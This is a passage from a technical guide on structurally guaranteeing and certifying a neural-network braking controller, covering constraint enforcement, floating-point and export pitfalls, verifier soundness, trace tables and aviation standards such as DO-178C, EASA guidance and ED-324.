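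Even the format guarantee can fail, because most programs limit the length of the output and an answer can reach the limit before its last bracket. The result is then not valid JSON, although every token was permitted. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, address this by calculating in advance how far each partial answer is from a complete one, so that the program can steer towards an ending before the limit.

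Rules can also cover some of the content, if engineers can define it. A robot's plan may be correctly formatted and still list putting down an object before picking it up. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) adds a second rule that works on whole actions and enforces their order. The rule can do this using the plan alone, but it cannot check whether the object is really on the table.

### When a rule is only as good as its inputs

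Some rules use only the network's output. Clipping for R1 needs only the value of a, and a format rule needs only the text so far. The program stores both exactly, so measurement errors cannot affect these guarantees. The rule for R4 also uses the gap and the closing speed, which come from sensors.

Suppose the true gap is 4 metres, the closing speed is 1 m/s, and the sensor reports a gap of 5.5 metres. The condition d < 5 is false, so the rule does not apply and the vehicle brakes at the network's 2.9 m/s² instead of 6, even though the code is correct and passes its tests. If the error never exceeds 1.5 metres, engineers can cover every true gap below 5 metres by applying the rule whenever the reading is below 6.5 metres. The vehicle will then also brake hard at some true gaps of up to 8 metres. The closing speed needs a similar margin, because a small error can turn a slightly positive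 speed into a negative one and switch the rule off.

The same weakness affects the other forms. A safety net returns the correct advisory for the intruder's reported position, even if the intruder is somewhere else. The monitor that switches to full braking calculates the stopping distance from the measured speed, so if it shares a faulty sensor with the network, both will fail together. A separate sensor for the rule makes this less likely.

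Margins don't help if the input comes from another network and nobody can limit its error. The rule "If the camera network reports a pedestrian, brake at 8 m/s²" is easy to write, trace and test, but it doesn't trigger braking when the network misses a pedestrian. A complete trace of the rule must also cover the camera network, whose weights nobody can trace. A rule that brakes for any object that a radar detects within a stated distance avoids this problem, provided that engineers can establish how often the radar misses an object.

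## Checking that the guarantees survive combination and deployment

Each of the requirements R1 to R5 has a construction that meets it. The car must meet all five at once, in a program that runs on its own processor. A guarantee proved at one point in the chain still holds at the brakes only if every later operation preserves it.

### Combining operations

Clipping to fixed limits preserves R2, because a higher raw output never gives a lower clipped output. Limits that vary with the input can break R2. For example, an upper limit that drops as the gap shrinks can reduce the braking.

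Averaging over y and −y also preserves R2. When the gap shrinks, neither f(d, v, y) nor f(d, v, −y) falls, so their average cannot fall. It preserves R1 too, because the average of two numbers between 0 and 8 lies between 0 and 8. Averaging is guaranteed to give a permitted value only if the permitted values form an unbroken range. If the brakes could apply either nothing or at least 1 m/s², averaging 0 and 1 would give 0.5 m/s², which is not permitted.

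Projection onto a joint limit can break monotonicity. Suppose a network sets front and back braking, f and b, with f + b ≤ 8, and neither may decrease as the gap to an object shrinks. At one gap the network returns (4, 4), which is within the limit. At a smaller gap it returns (6, 4), which adds up to 10, so the projection subtracts 1 from each and returns (5, 3). The back brake has eased from 4 to 3 even though the object is closer. Total braking is 8 both times, so the requirement still holds for the total but not for each brake.

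Each limit can be written as a weighted sum of the outputs that must not exceed a constant. *Self-dual cones, generalized lattice operations and isotone projections* (2012) proves that if the permitted set is convex and has an interior, projection preserves the order of all raw outputs exactly when no limit on the set's boundary has two weights of the same sign. The limits f ≤ 5 and b − f ≤ 0 pass this test, but f + b ≤ 8 fails it. A team could replace the joint limit with f ≤ 5 and b ≤ 3, which keeps the total within 8 and restores the guarantee for each brake, but the controller could then no longer choose (4, 4).

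| Operation | R1 (range) | R2 (monotonicity) | R3 (symmetry) | R5 (limited change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to fixed limits | Enforced | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Averaging over y and −y | Kept | Kept | Enforced | Kept |
| Taking the larger of two values | Kept if both meet it | Kept if both meet it | Kept if both meet it | Kept if both meet it |
| Replacing the output in one region | Kept if the new value is in range | Can fail at the region's edge | Kept if the rule treats y and −y alike | Can fail at the region's edge |
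| Projecting onto a fixed joint limit | Enforced | Can fail for a single output | Kept | Kept for the outputs together, can fail for one |

### Two conflicts at the 5-metre line

R4 requires braking of at least 6 m/s² below 5 metres. An engineer might write it as

if d < 5 and v > 0: a = 6

At v = 25 the network returns 8.75 at d = 6 and 9.25 at d = 4, and clipping turns both into 8. The rule then replaces the 8 at d = 4 with 6. The program still meets R4, but braking now falls as the gap shrinks, which violates R2. If the rule sets a = max(a, 6) instead, the 8 stays. R2 then holds everywhere, because a shrinking gap or a rising speed can take the car into the region where the rule applies but never out of it.

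Taking the larger value still violates R5. At v = 1 the braking is 3.0 at exactly 5 metres and 6 just below. R5 allows 0.5 per metre, so a rise of 3 has to be spread over at least 6 metres. A sloping minimum does this:

m(d) = min(6, max(0, 8.5 − 0.5d))

if v > 0: a = max(a, m(d))

The minimum, m, is 6 for gaps up to 5 metres, falls to 3.5 at 10 metres and reaches 0 at 17 metres. The clipped network changes by at most 0.25 per metre and m by at most 0.5, so the larger of the two also changes by at most 0.5. Neither falls when the gap shrinks, which preserves R2, and m never exceeds 6, which preserves R1.

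R4 requires braking of 6 at gaps arbitrarily close to 5 metres, and R5 lets the braking drop by only 0.5 for each metre beyond that, so any controller that meets both must brake at least as hard as m(d) whenever v is positive. Enforcing this minimum increases braking at low speed. At d = 10 and v = 1, with the object 10 seconds away, braking doubles from 1.75 to 3.5, which a driver might well consider needless. The team can accept this, narrow the operating range, or relax R4 or R5. If the team keeps the sloping minimum, it has to record that minimum as a derived requirement.

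One jump remains, at d = 4, where braking goes from 3 to 6 as soon as v rises above 0. None of the six requirements limits how much braking can change per unit of speed.

The backup controller that brakes fully when the car can only just stop conflicts with R5 in the same way. At v = 20 it raises the braking from about 3.3 to 8 at a gap of 27 metres. A slope of 0.5 per metre would have to begin at a gap of 43 metres, so a team may prefer to exempt emergency braking from R5.

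### From the trained network to the deployed file

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a much smaller processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to document every transformation and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. Changing the processor or development environment requires a new impact analysis.

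The first risk is in the code that prepares the inputs. The controller defines v as positive when the gap is shrinking, but a radar may report the gap's rate of change, which is negative when the gap shrinks. If the code doesn't flip the sign, an object 10 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s enters the network as d = 10, v = −10. Both h1 and h2 are then 0, so the controller does not brake, although it should brake at 4. The rule for R4 doesn't trigger either, because it requires a positive v. Every stored weight still has the right sign, so a script that checks only the weights won't detect the error.

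Exporters often merge neighbouring layers to save time. They commonly merge batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each weighted sum, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a trained factor and adds a trained constant. These four values stay fixed after training, so the exporter can fold them into the weights and bias of the layer before. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a factor of −1.5, a weight of 0.2 is exported as 0.2 · (−1.5) / 0.5 = −0.6. A team that constrained the weights but not the factor could pass a check on the training file and deploy a network without the guarantee.

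The team therefore has to check the exported file. If it contains a negative weight, the sign argument no longer applies, but R2 may still hold, and the team can check it by multiplying the signs along each path or running a solver. Exporters also save only the operations that belong to the network. If the clipping step is in the surrounding training script, the export omits it and the deployed controller no longer meets R1.

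Quantisation replaces each weight with a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, which shrinks the file and lets the processor use integers. Rounding to the nearest multiple can turn a small positive weight into zero but never into a negative number, so sign conditions still hold. However, rounding can increase a Lipschitz bound. With a step of 0.06, the first-layer weights on d change from −0.1 and −0.3 to −0.12 and −0.30, and the bound per metre rises from 0.25 to 0.12 + 0.5·0.30 = 0.27. Rounding changes each first-layer weight by at most half a step, or 0.03, so the bound could not exceed 0.25 + 0.03·(1 + 0.5) = 0.295.

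Adding integers gives the same exact result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point to fixed-point arithmetic, which works on scaled integers with a bounded rounding error, as a way to make proofs apply to the deployed network. But an overflow can still break the guarantee. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers can reach 127 · 127 = 16,129, and three such products add up to 48,387. A signed 16-bit total can hold at most 32,767, so this sum would wrap round to −17,149. ReLU would turn that into zero when the braking should be strongest. A total with more bits prevents the overflow. Arithmetic that stops at the limit instead of wrapping at least ensures that a larger sum never comes out below a smaller one.

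Code for small processors may also replace functions such as the sigmoid with approximations that need less computation. The first terms of the sigmoid's Taylor series are 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48. Multiplied by 8, as in the scaled sigmoid, they give 6.67 at z = 2 and 5.5 at z = 3, where the true values are 7.05 and 7.62, so a higher raw output produces weaker braking. A table of values that never decrease, joined by straight lines, avoids the problem.

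An optimization solver typically accepts a condition that fails by less than a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. A proof that braking never falls as the gap shrinks may then permit a fall of 0.000001 per metre, or 0.0001 over 100 metres. The team can require a slightly steeper slope to compensate, but not where the road is clear, because the correct slope there is exactly zero. Solver errors can also exceed the nominal tolerance. Szász and colleagues cite work by Zombori and others that exploited numerical flaws in a solver to mislead a verifier.

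### Rounding and order

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Under IEEE 754, the standard for this arithmetic, every addition or multiplication returns the exact result rounded to a number the format can store, normally the nearest one.

Correct rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Rounded to three digits, 1.231 and 1.234 both become 1.23, and 1.236 becomes 1.24. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) extends this to whole sums. Multiplying two numbers by the same non-negative weight preserves their order, and so does adding the same number to both. If a program adds up its products one at a time in a fixed order, raising one product cannot lower any partial sum that includes it.

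ReLU and clipping do not round, so the argument holds for every layer. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU is therefore exactly monotonic when it runs, as well as in theory. The negative weights on d in the first version don't break this, because each of those products still moves in only one direction as d increases.

The argument fails if the order of addition changes between runs. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If one run adds the small numbers first and the next starts with 100, the result falls from 101 to 100 even if the second 0.4 has risen to 0.45. Parallel processors can change the order from run to run, and Szász and colleagues treat this variation as a normal part of deployment. A simple loop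 on one processor core keeps the order fixed.

Constructions that rely on cancellation lack this protection even in a fixed order. Nolte and colleagues add a term λx to a network g whose slope never goes below −λ, and where the output should stay flat, the two have to cancel exactly. Take g(x) = 1 − 0.7·(0.3x) and λ = 0.21, so that f(x) = g(x) + 0.21x equals 1 for every x. Three-digit arithmetic gives:

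| x | 0.3x | 0.7 · (0.3x) | g(x) | 0.21x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.04 | 1.21 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.848 | 1.00 |
| 4.06 | 1.22 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.853 | 0.999 |

The output falls as x rises. In single precision, which has about seven digits, such falls are far too small for a driver to notice, but R2 allows none. For the braking controller, a team could tighten the bound on g from 0.25 to 0.24 and leave the linear term at 0.25, which keeps the exact slope at least 0.01 away from zero. If the program also rounds the gap to the nearest centimetre, any two different gaps give exact outputs at least 0.0001 apart. The team then has to show that rounding errors in the network are smaller than that.

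R3 still holds exactly in the small controller. Computing |y| or −y involves no rounding, and a + b rounds to the same number as b + a, so the two-term average is identical for both sides. Averaging over four quarter turns of an image may not be exact, because turning the image changes the order in which the four terms are added, which can alter the last digit of the result.

R1 still holds if the program can store the limit exactly. It can store 8, but in single precision a limit of 7.9 becomes about 7.9000001. Missing readings are a bigger danger. A sensor may report one as NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is larger or smaller than any value gives false. Code that reduces a to 8 only "if a > 8" therefore lets NaN through. If d is NaN, "d < 5" is also false, so the R4 rule does not apply. The program needs an explicit test for NaN and a specified response.

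R5 cannot hold exactly because rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, as Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. At v = 10 and gaps of 4 to 8 metres, the controller's braking is also between 4 and 8, so single-precision values of both are about 0.0000005 apart. When the gap changes by one such step, the exact braking changes by a quarter of a step. The computed braking usually stays the same but occasionally changes by a whole step, which is a rate of 1 m/s² per metre, twice the limit.

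The requirement therefore needs a tolerance. For gaps up to 100 metres and closing speeds up to 30 m/s, single-precision rounding changes the controller's output by less than 0.00001. Two outputs can each be off by that much, so the program can meet a limit on the difference between them of 0.5 per metre plus 0.00002.

### Matrix units that do not preserve order

Many AI processors have special units for multiplying matrices, and some of these do not round after every addition. They line up all the terms with the largest one, drop the digits that fall off the end, add everything and round once. Mikaitis proved that such a unit can return a smaller sum when one of four or more terms rises. On an Nvidia A100, Mikaitis added eight ones to a ninth number:

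| Ninth number | Exact sum | Sum on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

The second number is 2²⁵. Just below it, the unit works in steps of 1, so each 1 is counted. From 2²⁵ upwards it works in steps of 2, and each 1 is lost before the addition. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) supports this explanation. Its test inputs, generated by a theorem prover, confirmed that these units leave intermediate sums unadjusted. The same happens around other powers of two. Dividing every number by 2²³ moves the failure to a braking of 4 m/s², where the drop is about 0.0000005. One advantage of such units is that the order of the terms makes no difference.

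Hardware varies widely. Mikaitis predicted from published specifications that Google's TPUv4i and Tesla's Dojo would behave like the A100 and that Intel's AMX would preserve order. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that Nvidia's mixed-precision units do not follow IEEE 754 and can give different results from one generation to the next. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that software settings cannot make units from different makers agree. Their tests indicate that AMD's MI100 adds 16-bit products exactly in groups of four and rounds once per group. Mikaitis's proofs imply that such sums preserve order.

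A network with the same weights can therefore be monotonic on one processor and not on another. A controller with two hidden units can use ordinary processor instructions. A team that needs a matrix unit can choose one that preserves order or add a small tolerance to R2.

### False certificates and verified certifiers

Most published failures concern robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change to an input within a given distance alters the network's classification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed early on that rounding can invalidate such a proof. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the additions. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable because each analysed the exact mathematical network rather than the program in use.

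Murray's results suggest that accidents of this kind are rare. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray could refute certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found no failures at the distances researchers normally certify for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Versions of the three classifiers altered in this way lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and at least 24, 204 and 370 of their certificates for test images were false. Rounding is therefore a serious risk mainly for teams that use weights from an untrusted source rather than training their own.

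*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents the certifier in those tests. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote it after finding the exploitable errors that Brau and colleagues mention in older code. One bug made the older code approve any output whose scores were all equal. The replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that proves that code meets its specification. It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its own results. But the specification is for a network that also calculates exactly, which is why Murray could still find false certificates.

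Murray's newer certifier adds an allowance for rounding in the network. It certifies an input for changes up to a distance ε only if, for every other class,

highest score − other score > L·ε + E₁ + E₂

Here L limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change in exact arithmetic, E₁ limits the effect of rounding on that difference at the input itself, and E₂ does so for every input within ε. The certifier also checks that no intermediate result can overflow. Before deployment, a team can tighten the allowance by comparing the network with a double-precision run. The table gives the share of test inputs certified:

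| Test data | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | With tightened allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its inputs are very large compared with the changes to be certified. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point. The new method takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network, whereas calculating the norms for its largest layer alone took tens of hours with exact fractions.

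The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier tests. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory excludes sigmoid and tanh because computing them involves rounding. It also assumes IEEE arithmetic, so it does not cover matrix units like the A100's.

Neither certifier checks monotonicity. For R2 and R5, a team can write a much simpler program that reads the stored weights as exact fractions and checks their signs and sums.

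### Checks on the deployed program

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must integrate a network into the system before they can judge whether the implementation matches the trained network. The team should therefore run these checks on the final program and processor, and repeat them after any change to the weights, exporter, compiler or hardware. The checks sample only some inputs, so passing them does not replace the proofs.

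| Check | Symptom of a failure |
|---|---|
| Shrink the gap in small steps from 20 metres to 0, at v = 1 and v = 25 | Braking falls, or rises by more than 0.5 per metre plus the tolerance |
| With two brakes, record each one during the same test | One brake eases while the total stays at its limit |
| Present an object at d = 10, v = 10 through the real sensor interface | Braking is far from 4, for example 0 because a sign is reversed |
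| Force raw outputs of −2 and 11 | The program returns a value outside 0 to 8 |
| Read the signs and sizes of the weights in the exported file | A path has the wrong sign, or the bound per metre exceeds 0.5 |
| Step each activation function through its whole input range | An output is lower than the one before |
| Give an integer version the largest permitted inputs | Braking suddenly drops, often to zero |
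| Replace each input in turn with NaN | The output is NaN, or the specified response does not occur |
| Compare the outputs for y and −y digit by digit | Any difference, if the design uses \|y\| or a two-term average |
| Repeat one input many times under different processor loads | The last digits vary, so the order of addition is not fixed |
| Add eight ones to 33,554,430 and then to 33,554,432 on the matrix unit | The second sum is smaller |
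| Ask the solver for the worst slope as well as its verdict | The slope has the wrong sign but lies within the tolerance |
| Run the trained and deployed versions on the same stored inputs | They differ by more than the calculated rounding error |

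## Writing the trace and giving reviewers something to check

Proofs and test logs are of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell which of them supports which requirement. A trace table supplies those links, and each row should lead to something the reviewer can open and check. The braking controller's table refers to the following version of the program, which combines the earlier constructions:

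1. if d, v or y is missing: report a fault and return 0
2. s = |y|
3. h1 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v − 0.4s + 2)
4. h2 = max(0, −0.3d + 0.1v + 4)
5. z = h1 + 0.5·h2
6. a = min(8, max(0, z))
7. if v > 0: a = max(a, min(6, max(0, 8.5 − 0.5d)))

Training sets the numbers in lines 3 to 5. Engineers write everything else.

### The trace table

The last two rows, D1 and D2, are derived requirements.

| Requirement | Design element | Assumption | Proof or argument | Automated check | What reopens the entry |
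|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: braking from 0 to 8 | Lines 6 and 7 | The brake software reads a in m/s² | Line 6 returns 0 to 8, and line 7 never raises a above 6 | At v = 0, forced raw outputs of −2 and 11 give 0 and 8 | A change to line 6 or 7, or to the units |
| R2: braking never falls as d shrinks or v rises | The signs of six weights in lines 3 to 5 | v is positive when the gap shrinks | The sign argument, extended to lines 6 and 7 | The smallest constrained weight in the exported file is not negative | Retraining or export (rerun the check); a new input, activation function or processor |
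| R3: same braking for y and −y | Line 2 | The two sides of the road are alike | \|y\| = \|−y\|, and no later line uses y | Outputs for y and −y match digit for digit | A new input that depends on the side |
| R4: at least 6 when d < 5 and v > 0 | Line 7 | The sensors are accurate enough and report only objects in or near the car's path | Below 5 metres, 8.5 − 0.5d is above 6, so the minimum is 6 | At d = 4 and v = 1, a forced raw output of 0 gives 6 | A change to line 7 or the sensors |
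| R5: at most 0.5 per metre of gap | The weights on d and from the units to the output; the slope in line 7 | Single precision, with the agreed rounding tolerance | The network changes by at most 0.25 per metre and line 7 by at most 0.5 | The paths from d add up to no more than 0.5 | Retraining or export (rerun the check); a change to line 7 or the arithmetic |
| R6: no collisions, no needless braking | The whole program, mainly lines 3 to 5 | The test scenarios represent real driving | None | Results on a fixed set of scenarios | Any retraining; a change of car, sensor or roads |
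| D1: minimum braking that declines from 6 at 5 metres to 0 at 17 | Line 7 | The extra braking is acceptable | The formula itself | With a forced raw output of 0 and v = 1, gaps of 10, 17 and 50 metres give 3.5, 0 and 0 | A change to line 7, R4 or R5 |
| D2: a missing reading causes a fault report and no braking | Line 1 | The rest of the car responds to the fault | Code review | Replacing each input with NaN gives 0 and a fault | A change to line 1 or to the fault handling |

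After retraining, the entries for R1, R3, R4, D1 and D2 remain valid once someone has confirmed that their lines are still in the program. The argument for R2 and R5 still holds, but the team has to rerun the script that reads the weights. For R6, the team has to start again from the test results.

Reviewers should spend much of their time on the assumptions, because they cannot confirm those by reading the program. R4, for example, does not include the lateral offset. Without the assumption in R4's row, the car would brake at 6 m/s² for a parked car well to the side of its path.

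### Writing the checks

A check should be a sentence that a reviewer can understand without reading the script. For R2, it could be "With the signs of the two weights on d reversed, the smallest constrained weight in the exported file is not negative." The six values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 1 and 0.5, so the script reports 0.1. For R5, it could be "The product of the absolute weights along each path from d to the output, summed over all paths, is at most 0.5." The sum here is 0.25.

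The script should print these numbers, not just "pass", so that reviewers can see when a new release uses up most of the margin. It should also print a fingerprint of the file it read, such as a cryptographic hash. The program in the car should load only a file with the same fingerprint, so that the car runs the file the team checked.

The script also needs to count the weights. If an exporter renames a layer, a script that searches for the old name may find no weights and pass because none are negative. Requiring exactly six values catches this. The team can test the script by making one weight negative in a copy of the file and confirming that the check fails.

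### Why the declining minimum is a derived requirement

Line 7 reconciles R4 with R5 by having braking start well before the gap shrinks to 5 metres. R4 doesn't cover gaps of 5 to 17 metres, and whoever wrote it may never have considered braking at those distances.

D1 is a derived requirement under DO-178C, even though any controller that meets both R4 and R5 must brake at least this hard. The standard's definition also covers a requirement that specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify, and braking at 10 metres does this. The team also chose to keep both R4 and R5, when it could have asked for either to be relaxed. The table can therefore list R4 and R5 as the reasons for D1, but D1 still has to be assessed in the safety process.

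The extra braking is substantial. When an object is straight ahead and the closing speed v is between 3.5 and 8 m/s, line 7 overrides the network if the gap is below 18 − v metres. At 5 m/s, the car brakes at any gap under 13 metres, and braking that early could surprise the driver behind.

Steady driving behind another car may be worse. At a constant gap of 8 metres, the measured closing speed v will hover around zero. The braking is 2.0 at v = 0 and 4.5 when v is even slightly positive, so sensor noise could make the car brake in jerks. R4 alone would cause these jumps only below 5 metres, but D1 extends them to gaps of about 16 metres. The team could phase in the minimum as v rises from 0 to 0.5 m/s, but R4 applies to every positive v, so the people responsible for R4 would have to change it first. They will learn of the problem only if the team reports D1 to them.

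The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two records of this exchange in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024): evidence that every derived requirement reached the system and safety processes, and evidence that someone validated it and determined its effect on those processes. EASA also wants assessors to work out which function the requirement supports, so they can classify the consequences of a failure. A row for D1 is therefore incomplete without the assessors' reply.

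D2 needs the same treatment. Returning 0 when the radar drops a reading prevents needless emergency braking, but the car also won't brake if there is a real object ahead. The assessors may prefer to hold the last valid value for a fraction of a second.

### What R6 gets instead of a structural guarantee

R6 requires the car to avoid collisions without braking needlessly. No line of the program enforces this, so the row for R6 links to data and test results. The team first has to make the requirement measurable. It might require no collision in any test scenario where braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented one, and no more than one braking above 3 m/s² per 1,000 kilometres without an object in the car's path. The second target gives "needless" a definition that people can dispute.

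The next link in the trace is to the data. EASA suggests dividing the range of operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. With ten ranges of gap, six of closing speed and four of lateral offset, the controller has 240 boxes. If 30 of them are empty, the entry should list them so that a reviewer can ask whether those situations never occur or nobody recorded them. The boxes do not cover conditions missing from the list of inputs, such as a wet road.

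The test examples have to be separate from the training examples. EASA warns that going back to training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, because the team has now used it to improve the network. The record for R6 should therefore state how many times the team has tested on the same set.

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. One formula it gives, from statistical learning theory, applies to errors that either happen or do not, such as failing to brake when necessary:

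difference in error rate < √[(k·ln(2n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and k is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the type of model can fit. With k = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.089, so even a very simple model could have an error rate almost 9 percentage points higher in service than in training. EASA acknowledges that the limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

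With a separate test set of 10,000 scenarios, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter limit of about 1.2 percentage points at the same confidence, whatever the size of the network. Both calculations assume that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real driving, which is the assumption in R6's row.

### Matching the evidence to the guarantee

A reviewer can judge lines 1, 2, 6 and 7 by reading them, and unit tests can cover every branch. The weight conditions for R2 and R5 need both a mathematical argument and a check. The team writes the argument once to explain why the signs are sufficient, and the check confirms that the signs are right in this release. If a team uses a solver instead, the row should link to the property and input range analysed, the solver's version and settings, and the fingerprint of the network file.

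Testing still matters when a proof exists, because a proof applies to formulas and the car runs a program. Suppose a programmer types 0.05 instead of 0.5 in line 7:

if v > 0: a = max(a, min(6, max(0, 8.5 − 0.05d)))

The minimum is still 6 below 5 metres, so R4 holds. The braking stays between 0 and 8, never falls as the gap shrinks, does not depend on the side and changes by at most 0.25 per metre. All five guarantees still hold, but the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more for every approaching object up to 50 metres away. The test for D1 catches the error because the braking at 10 metres should be 3.5 but is 6. If the team had left D1 out of the table, only the driving tests for R6 would be likely to reveal the mistake.

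DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, similarly allows proofs to replace some tests but still calls for tests on the target computer.

### When a tool needs qualification

Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works well enough for a stated use. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 defines five levels of rigour.

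The training program writes numbers that end up in the car, but R2 and R5 do not depend on it being correct if a script reads the exported file and checks the signs and path totals. Even if the training program had a serious bug, the script would reject a file that fails either check. The same applies to the exporter. R6 does not depend on either tool if the team runs its tests on the deployed program.

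If the team skips the check, it relies on the training program to keep the weights non-negative. EASA's concept paper asks applicants to document the credit they seek from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe minimising this reliance as the preferred approach. It also takes much less work, because a typical training environment includes several large software libraries that would otherwise need to be qualified.

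Checking the exported file means relying on the script that does the check. If the script wrongly reports a pass, nobody may notice. For software at design assurance level C, DO-178C would place a script that can only miss an error at the least demanding of its five tool qualification levels. A program that can put errors into the product would need the third level. A short script that reads ten numbers is also much easier to examine than a training library.

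For the braking controller, a second engineer could check the six signs and one sum by hand in a few minutes, so the script would not need to be qualified. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, saying that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A network with 100,000 weights is too large to verify by hand.

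In the car industry, ISO 26262 similarly grades a tool by whether its errors could introduce or hide a fault in the product, and by how likely the team is to notice those errors.

### DO-178C and the European proposals

From level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to write low-level requirements, trace them to the high-level ones and trace the source code to the low-level ones. The fixed lines of the controller can satisfy all of this, but lines 3 to 5 can do so only in part. A low-level requirement that the weight on v in line 3 must not be negative can be traced to R2, but no requirement accounts for the weight being 0.2 rather than 0.3.

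DO-178C has a category, parameter data items, for numbers that developers keep in a separate file. The requirements specify the file's structure and the properties of its entries. Sign conditions fit this format well. But verification also has to show that each entry has the correct value, and nobody can say what the correct value of an individual trained weight is.

EASA's concept paper was written for this gap. It is guidance and not yet a binding rule, and it applies to networks that do not learn in service. If the controller braked a taxiing aircraft instead of a car, its trace table could answer several of EASA's objectives:

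| What EASA asks of the applicant | What the trace table supplies |
|---|---|
| Describe the model's architecture | Lines 2 to 6, and the conditions on the weights |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety process and validate them | D1 and D2, with the assessors' replies |
| Verify the trained model against its requirements, with test cases for all of them | The automated checks and the results for R6 |
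| List the properties that conversion must preserve, and verify them afterwards | The signs for R2 and the path total for R5, read from the exported file |
| State the credit taken from the training environment | None |

Under the objective on architecture, applicants only have to describe the structure, not show that it enforces a requirement, so a team that offers such an argument has to decide where to put it. The best place is probably under the objective on preserved properties, for which EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods. In its guidance on robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but says that current ones appear limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions of the input. The sign argument, by contrast, covers every input.

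The concept paper's guidance on traceability is mainly about data. Applicants have to trace each dataset back to its source through every processing step. EASA accepts that the learning process produces requirements "which may not be always traceable" to higher-level ones, and treats these as derived requirements.

EASA is still preparing the binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so a team that follows Issue 2 now is unlikely to waste its effort. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bans learning during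 operation. It also requires traceable data.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic or knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present. Symbolic AI is the closest of these to fixed rules like line 7, although a team can already develop that line as ordinary software.

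### The draft standard ED-324

The aviation industry is drafting its own standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE in Europe calls ED-324 and SAE International in the United States calls ARP6983. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. The current target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in June 2027. A team starting a project now should not rely on either date.

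SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue to supervised learning, networks that stay fixed in service, and levels up to C. It states that the low-level design the machine develops cannot be traced directly to functional needs. The draft therefore sets objectives for the learning process, and their number and strictness depend on the safety effect of a failure. The presentation does not mention structural guarantees.

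The draft's concept of a "machine learning constituent" affects how a team should divide its program. A constituent is a bounded set of models, together with the data processing they need to run, that developers treat as one unit for assurance. Lines 2 to 6 would fit into such a unit. Line 7 could go in a separate item of conventional software, which the team can develop and trace under DO-178C. A reviewer could then approve the rule for R4 and D1 without first accepting a new method for networks.

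### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level network

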